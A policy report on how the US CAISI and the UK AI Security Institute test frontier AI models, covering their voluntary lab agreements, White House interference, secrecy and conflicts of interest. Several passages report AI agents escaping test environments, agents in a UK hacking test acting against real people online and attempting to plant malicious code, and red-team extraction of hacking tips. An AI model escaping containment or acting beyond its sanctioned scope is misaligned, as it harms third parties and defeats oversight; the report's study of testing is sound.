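The institute grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. In 2024 it convened a consortium that grew to more than 280 members, including the major labs, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). A group of that size can collect views on draft guidelines, but labs are unlikely to discuss an unreleased model's weaknesses in front of their rivals and hundreds of other organisations. For that the institute needed agreements with individual labs, and it signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute.

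In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" successor to the AI Safety Institute, in a statement listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page. The new centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, according to NIST (2025). It would also help companies write voluntary standards.

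The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. One small office therefore has to look for faults in American models and defend their makers abroad. The FDA had similar mixed motives when it joined the drug-testing talks, but it kept the power to reject a drug.

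The renamed centre went on testing AI, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted. The consortium also survived the renaming, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, but it changed more than the centre did. NIST has since announced that the consortium will focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups working on measurement and evaluation.

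### What the labs agreed to

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, is a written agreement on cooperation that is not normally legally binding. Neither statement specified which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labs conceded more or less than before.

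The agreements let the centre test a model before its release and keep assessing it afterwards, and they also cover joint research. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model will often refuse to help with a cyberattack, which reveals little about what the model could do. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards can use the abilities those refusals hide. To measure these abilities, testers need a version that does not refuse.

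The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a reason for this in *It feels like early COVID* (Gold, CNN, August 2026). He argued that only a government can properly check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a taskforce of national security experts that the centre convenes.

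The agreements clearly give the centre more information. The FDA could have obtained nearly all of Biogen's data through its ordinary powers, but the centre has no such powers, so without the agreements it would see only what any customer sees.

The centre can do little with what it learns, however. The May announcement says the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements", and it includes no duty to delay a release after a bad result and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. A lab that disliked the centre's questions could presumably stop cooperating.

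### A director for four days

The centre's trouble in 2026 began in April, when the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The defence secretary had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

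Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, which was a reasonable objection to hiring him. But that was not the reported reason he lost the job, and he could have recused himself from Anthropic's cases. If he did lose it because of political dislike of Anthropic, his successors had reason to worry about how the White House would view their own dealings with the company.

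Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, according to a report in The Information that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised in October.

The announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements stayed on the centre's website for only a few days. Sources told Gold that the White House asked the centre to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told the centre to step back, stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies.

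### The order of 2 June and the halt to publication

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading role in testing to other parts of the government. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified measure of AI models' hacking ability (letter published by Senator Budd's office, 2026). They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

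A company that joins the voluntary scheme gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement under which the director of the NSA both helps to set the classified standard and has the final say on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres, which already work on classified projects and do not depend on the labs for money.

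A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The centre would continue testing and working with other agencies, according to the Journal's account as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold's later report that the centre could not attend meetings between agencies suggests it was more isolated. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

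The government was slow to explain the voluntary scheme. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). People at the AI companies told CNN that month that they were unsure which models the framework covered. It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

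### The case for secrecy

The administration had serious reasons for keeping some of this work secret. In April Anthropic had said its Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous for general release. Officials feared that people would use such models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers can learn from a detailed public evaluation which model is worth stealing or tricking, and for what purpose. Keeping a benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass it.

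The choice of the NSA is also easy to defend, since the agency has far more hacking expertise than a small standards office. In his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the need for secrecy and the NSA's role, but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" because other researchers and companies build on it. Some defenders of the administration argued that rules written now would soon be out of date, and officials worried that heavy regulation would let China catch up.

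These reasons justify withholding test results that would help an attacker, but they do not explain the deletion of the May announcement, which named three companies and gave the general terms of their agreements without reporting any test results. It is also not obvious why a company, or the public, should not know which kinds of model a voluntary scheme covers.

The halt was also incomplete. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's website also lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which its developer released two weeks after the June order.

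Part of the difference may be technical. Both Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and test them, and attackers would learn little from a published assessment that they could not find out for themselves. An assessment of an unreleased American model would reveal more, and publishing it might break a promise to the lab. Even so, Americans can read their government's findings on Chinese models but not on the American models that far more of them probably use.

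The national-security argument is weakest for findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, because it is hard to see how they would help a hacker. In a letter to Lutnick of 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing these findings. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and publish the results "as appropriate".

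### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, in the second week of June. The Commerce Department then used its export-control powers to force the company to withdraw both models, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Anthropic called the government's action overblown and not grounded in technical facts, and OpenAI said the approach was not sustainable. The government later relented, and both companies released their models widely.

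The centre existed to inform decisions like this one. It is part of the department that issued the ban, and it had agreements with both companies. According to Transformer, officials briefed Fall on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the company took it offline. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

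Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence. It attributed the outcome to a contest between people with access to the president, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Outsiders can't be entirely sure of this conclusion, because a confidential briefing can change a minister's mind without leaving any trace. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models also support it, listing several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported some through classified channels, in which case its work could be better than its public record suggests.

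### Did Fall resign?

Fall left in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his departure as a resignation. A Commerce Department spokesperson also told Reuters that he had resigned, according to TechNews' Chinese-language report *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In his letter, Khanna says that Fall resigned, but also cites public reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. These accounts may describe the same event, since an official can resign because a superior told him to.

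*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI. He still held both posts in November. A testing agency without a permanent director is in a poor position to refuse a request from the White House or a lab.

### The accord of 29 September

By August Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting that a model had got out of its test environment. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft is not among the signatories, although it signed a testing agreement in May.

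Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a developer should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
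3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of the others and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The design is sensible within limits, because people who run a control are bad judges of whether it works. The value of the third layer depends on who picks and pays the auditor. A company that can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one has the same advantage as a bank that can choose its regulator.

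All the reports go to the company's board. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault fulfils the accord by telling the directors, even if the government and the public never hear of it. As Mascellino describes it, the accord gives the centre no part in this, although the centre has more experience testing these companies' models than most auditors could have.

According to Mascellino, the companies will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The government asked for this working group, but the published accounts of the accord mention no seat for officials. Because the president signed the accord, the government has lent its name to the group without securing a way to learn what happens in it. Its officials therefore lose one benefit of staying out, which is avoiding the risk of seeming to endorse whatever the companies decide. Health officials had that problem on the Coalition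 for Health AI's board. The W3C group on Do Not Track, by contrast, included a government technologist and put its minutes online.

The accord sets no penalties, though its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

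The pledge might have some force under existing law, because the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception, as it had hoped to do with Do Not Track. Such a case would be difficult because the accord describes what companies "should" do and is vague about how. It would be easier to pursue a company that falsely stated in public that an independent auditor had checked its controls.

The accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop their models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that it will therefore not slow the race between them, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. In his economic model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into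 research.

In Gan's model, slowing down reduces risk more than extra safety work alone. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule would lower it to 4.1%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not predictions, and the 75% is an assumption Gan took from another group's worked example. His argument about incentives is more useful, and it applies to any voluntary agreement that deals only with audits.

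### What has happened since September

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre changed its name to match. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and contact with industry, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

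On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. By November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials whom the Associated Press interviewed for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

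Some people think the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a temporary loan brings its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. The decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 also support the case for moving the centre closer to decision-makers, because it had technical knowledge then but was too far from them.

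Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They have no example of an altered finding, though the secrecy would make one hard to discover. But under the October plan, the centre's senior officials would report to Cairncross, who helped stop their reports in June. An official who wanted to tell the president that a favoured company's model is unsafe would have to go through people who also negotiate with that company.

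The Associated Press also found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord. As of early December, no announcement had assigned that job to the centre.

The centre has started to publish some work again. By 5 December NIST had listed a set of practices for handling incidents during model training and testing, along with draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using AI. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. Both documents cover methods and should help other testers, but neither includes results for a particular American model.

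### Pressure from above

Most cases of capture that worry scholars begin with a company, but the centre's record in 2026 looks different. Its access to models grew, while the White House removed one director, reduced what the centre could publish and made the important decisions outside it. In the detection-and-action model from the first section, the centre became better at detecting danger but worse at acting on it, because it could publish less.

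As far as anyone knows, the labs did not ask for this. OpenAI called for a stronger centre the week before the halt to publication became public, and much of the industry told CNN that the centre was its natural contact in the government. Their support does not prove that the centre was independent, since a lab may well prefer a skilled tester that cannot punish it to an agency that can. The sudden export ban on Anthropic's models showed the companies what less expert intervention looked like.

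Industry influence did not disappear either. Business leaders and industry-friendly advisers took part in the arguments over Mythos and Fable, but they went to the White House and did not need to win over the centre's staff. Rules that keep testers at a distance from labs would not have affected this. Strict conflict-of-interest rules and staff rotation help when a bank examiner sympathises with the bank, but they do little when the pressure comes from the examiner's own superior.

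The loss of trust is easiest to see in Congress, where a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman both objected to the halt to publication within eleven weeks of the June order's signing. Neither complained that the centre was too close to the labs. Senator Budd praised its staff as a trusted resource for American AI companies.

The White House could do all this quickly because no law sets out the centre's duties, and nobody in the government or the labs has to act on its findings. Several bills would change that. Until one passes, the centre's agreements with the labs are probably more secure than its position within the government, since the five companies kept supplying models through a year when the centre had three different heads.

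## The UK AI Security Institute and the AI labs

The British government's AI Security Institute has had steadier political support, more money and more staff than the US centre. Like the US centre, it has no power to make companies submit their models, and in September 2026 Anthropic released one without submitting it to the institute first.

### A promise made in Downing Street

In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded each of them to let a team of officials test new models before release. In a speech that June he described the promise as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

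Officials then asked the labs for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by chatting with them. The labs refused because they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask. The government dropped the request once it realised that its planned tests could run through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake, and thought it more important to stay on good terms with the labs.

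Testing on the labs' own servers created another problem, because a company that watched the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The labs agreed not to log the tests or make testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The institute presumably has to take the labs' word about the logs, since the labs own the servers.

Sunak made the team a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when TIME's article was published, said, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

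### What the agreements cover

In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the institute, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, describes the memorandum as non-binding. Much of it concerns using Anthropic's Claude model in public services and supporting British startups. It also commits the company to working with the institute to "research and evaluate AI capabilities and potential security risks".

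Google DeepMind had given the institute models to test since 2023, and in December 2025 the two signed a research memorandum. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company promised to share "proprietary models, data and ideas". They listed three subjects: monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, AI's social and emotional effects on people, and its effects on the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* leaves the social and emotional effects out of its list of initial subjects.

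OpenAI and Microsoft have also agreed to share models before release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Beyond access to a chat window, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

These accounts are vague on the terms that matter most to outsiders:

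| Subject | What the accounts state | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | DeepMind and the institute will produce "joint reports and publications" | Whether a lab can review, delay or block a paper |
| Confidentiality | The institute often withholds results, citing security and intellectual property | Which results a lab can insist on keeping secret |
| Other governments | The British and American testing bodies have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing | Whether a lab must consent before its results go abroad |

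Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the labs have a right to check drafts for trade secrets, which would be easy to defend, or a right to block publication. If labs could block publication, the public would see only the findings they accepted.

Joint papers on general methods, such as how to monitor a model's reasoning, pose little risk. A joint verdict on a lab's product would be more worrying, because readers could not tell whose view they were reading, as with the briefing document that the FDA wrote with Biogen. The institute avoided this in December 2026, when its technical report on two OpenAI models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), listed only its own Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as author.

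### What early access has produced

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. The institute published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute could not have learned this without access to the unreleased model. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the evaluation had made many countries "extremely interested" in working with the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

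Labs also use the institute's findings to fix their models. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their faults, shares its findings with the companies. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

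The repairs are gains, but they have not made the models secure. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and Davies's team had recently needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Fixing particular weaknesses is also a much smaller burden on a lab than postponing a release, so a lab's willingness to fix them is little evidence of how it would respond to a finding it could not fix in time.

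### The December report on OpenAI's models

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many good defensive practices.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

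The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states near the start that its results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models, because the institute had turned off their cyber safeguards. The test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

The report does not seem written to protect OpenAI. In it, the institute agrees with OpenAI that both models have reached "Critical", the company's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability. But OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in mid-November, so the report did not contradict the company. A harder test of independence would be whether the institute would publish a finding that a model is more dangerous than its developer rated it.

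The timing also limited the report's influence on the release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch, from 10 to 13 November, but published the report on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have received the results privately in time, but the public and the companies that needed to improve their defences did not.

### An escape from the institute's own tests

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute had the same kind of accident as the labs it tests. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test, according to its *Incident Report*. AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published a report on 4 August.

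eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported 19 such actions across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried but failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure the most they could do. It disclosed the failure within a week, which was better than the FDA's handling of its missing meeting records. The accident may still make it harder for the institute to criticise a lab for poor containment.

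### Compared with the US centre

| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | £360 million (about $480 million) in total | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | About 100 | Less than a third as many |
| Weaknesses credited to it in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The two funding figures cover different periods. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, which implies a little under $90 million a year.

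A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. A count of the findings credited in these cards is a rough measure, because the lab decides what to publish and the count covers only a few models. The cards credit no findings to the American centre, but in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with it and the British institute to find and fix weaknesses.

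Money probably explains much of the difference, but the British institute is also closer to the people who make decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI while working there, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It also kept publishing results for American models after the White House halted the US centre's reports.

### What the institute does not get

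In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body on AI and data, published *Safety first?*, a critique of voluntary testing that drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. At that time, three of the four main developers had reportedly not given the UK AI Security Institute the early access it had requested to their latest models.

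The critique also described limits on what the institute could do with its access. Testers could usually only send prompts to a model and could not examine its training data. A lab could also change a model after the test, so the public might use a different version from the one the institute had examined. Most importantly, the institute could not block a release or set conditions on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing medicines against standards set by the drug company alone, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

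Access has improved a great deal since then. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institute has now tested more than 30 models, and labs give it versions with safeguards turned off. But as of May 2026, its researchers still received no information on how labs train their leading models, according to The New York Times, and the institute still has no say over release.

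Without training information, testers can see that a model behaves dangerously but have little evidence of why, or of whether the lab could have prevented it earlier. They also cannot rule out dangers they did not think to test for. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out such dangers, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only at the labs. A system card that lists the institute's tests may therefore reassure readers more than it should. The health officials on the Coalition for Health AI's board had a similar problem when outsiders took their presence as approval.

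In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the UK AI Security Institute's "world-class technical capacity" but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute's main criticism had earlier concerned the AI Security Institute's access to models, and now concerned whether anyone could act on its findings.

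### When Washington said no

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at the start of September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Asked about this, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Such a mild response to a break in established cooperation suggests that a government has little room to complain when it depends on goodwill.

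Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. The White House had asked both companies not to show the models to the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico article cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for American officials to test first, but it does not require withholding a model from an ally until after its release.

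A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the start of the month, when the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been more cautious because the US government had banned exports of its models in June.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House had changed its mind by 11 October, after lobbying by Narayan. A month later, the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

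The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". Years of good relations with the labs did not protect the institute, because the labs answer to another government. Researchers at the University of Surrey have recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

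### Money, jobs and the labs

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his shares after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 reports suggested it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told The New York Times, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all." The sale removed his direct financial interest in the company but could not remove any sympathy he had for the people he had backed.

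The institute hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many gave up pay packages worth millions for what some call a government "tour of duty". CEPA says these hires helped build trust with the labs.

People on a tour of duty at the institute usually expect to leave, and the labs are the obvious next employers. Similar job prospects did not seem to make bank examiners more lenient. But the institute has no rules to enforce, so a lab would value a tester mainly for skill at finding weaknesses. Ambitious testers therefore have reason to look hard for them, but less reason to publish something that would embarrass a future employer.

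Lab money also helps fund the institute's research programme. In July 2025 the department launched a research project on safeguarding AI development whose partners included Anthropic, Amazon and a Canadian government body. ACOBA's letter does not give the companies' contributions or the terms attached to them. The size of the risk depends on those terms, particularly whether the companies can influence which research gets funded. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need the companies' money to survive. ICH, by contrast, had to reform its finances to reduce its dependence on drug companies.

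The department's commercial interests are a more serious conflict. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the department announced the Anthropic memorandum on the same day it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The renamed body would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Neither side disclosed financial terms, and the government said it would seek similar partnerships with other AI companies. The DeepMind research memorandum was also part of a broader partnership between the company and the department.

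A single department therefore promotes the labs' products, hopes for their investment and tests their models for danger. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding as a result. But a damaging report on Claude would now also raise questions about the government's use of it, so officials outside the institute have a reason to prefer that problems be fixed without publicity.

### Rishi Sunak's post at Anthropic

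In September 2025 ACOBA advised Sunak on a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. He said that he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The committee set these conditions:

- He must not use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or contact it on the company's behalf.
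- For the same period, he must not advise the company on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- For the same period, he must limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics that do not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Sunak left office in July 2024, so only the first condition still applies. Anthropic agreed to keep his role separate from any lobbying.

ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions he had taken in office. It gave weight to his limited dealings with Anthropic, which he had met only once, at a round-table in May 2023. But according to TIME, he obtained the promise of early access on which the institute still depends at that meeting. The Cabinet Office also told the committee that the government's agreements with Anthropic came after he left. This is true of the two agreements it cited, but it leaves out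 the 2023 promise.

The institute's founder later took a job with Anthropic, a company it tests, which puts the institute's legitimacy at risk. This does not mean that he did Anthropic a favour, because the promise placed a burden on the company and its two main rivals accepted the same one.

### The case for staying close

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers have no common standard for safety research, and that only governments can test for some national security risks because testing for them requires very sensitive knowledge. It also promised "publicly accountable evaluations". Keeping many results secret fits poorly with that promise, although there are sound security reasons for some of the secrecy.

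Narayan argued in DIGIT that working directly with developers lets the institute find weaknesses and fix them "before they are widely used". The GPT-5 repairs support his argument. A published warning would have reached OpenAI too, but attackers would also have learned from it where to look.

In an account of its 2025 work, the AI Security Institute attributes the labs' continued cooperation to evaluations that are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". The labs also cooperate because they get expert testing by people with access to national security knowledge, and because they can tell customers and lawmakers that a government has examined their models.

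Several practices limit the risks of this closeness. The institute runs on public money, and its chair sold his shares. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can examine and reuse its methods, and it disclosed its own accident. But outsiders still cannot tell from these measures which findings the institute has kept private, and The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

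In the detection-and-action model, the institute has a high chance of finding a danger and a good chance of getting a fixable one repaired, but almost no chance of stopping a release. Britain has not legislated to change this, although Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that the AI Security Institute (AISI) should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to have the power to block releases, but by 2026 it was calling for a dedicated regulator. A separate regulator would answer much of the Tony Blair Institute's objection. Labs might still tell AISI less if its test results could reach an enforcer, just as the Bank of England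 found that its sources became more guarded after the currency scandal.

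## How an AI safety institute could structure its relationship with labs

An institute that works closely with labs needs to know what kinds of influence to expect. Two studies have looked at how AI companies try to influence policy, but they focus mainly on lawmakers and regulators, and neither examined a testing body from the inside.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the American institute had signed its first agreements with labs. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These six came up most often:

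| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Let outside groups in before a draft exists; require companies to report |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 | Disclose meetings and gifts; strengthen civil society |
| Academic capture | 10 | Independent funding, computing power and data for researchers |
| Information management, such as withholding facts | 9 | Reporting and monitoring duties that let officials check what companies tell them |
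| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Recruit officials from varied backgrounds; make them aware of the risk |
| Media capture | 7 | More transparency; stronger civil society |

Most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture.

The counts show which channels well-informed outsiders considered important. They do not measure how much any channel changed a decision, and the list may have prompted some answers. But most lobbying happens in private, and few other methods can study it. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and none described officials who identified with the AI industry the way some bank regulators had identified with banks.

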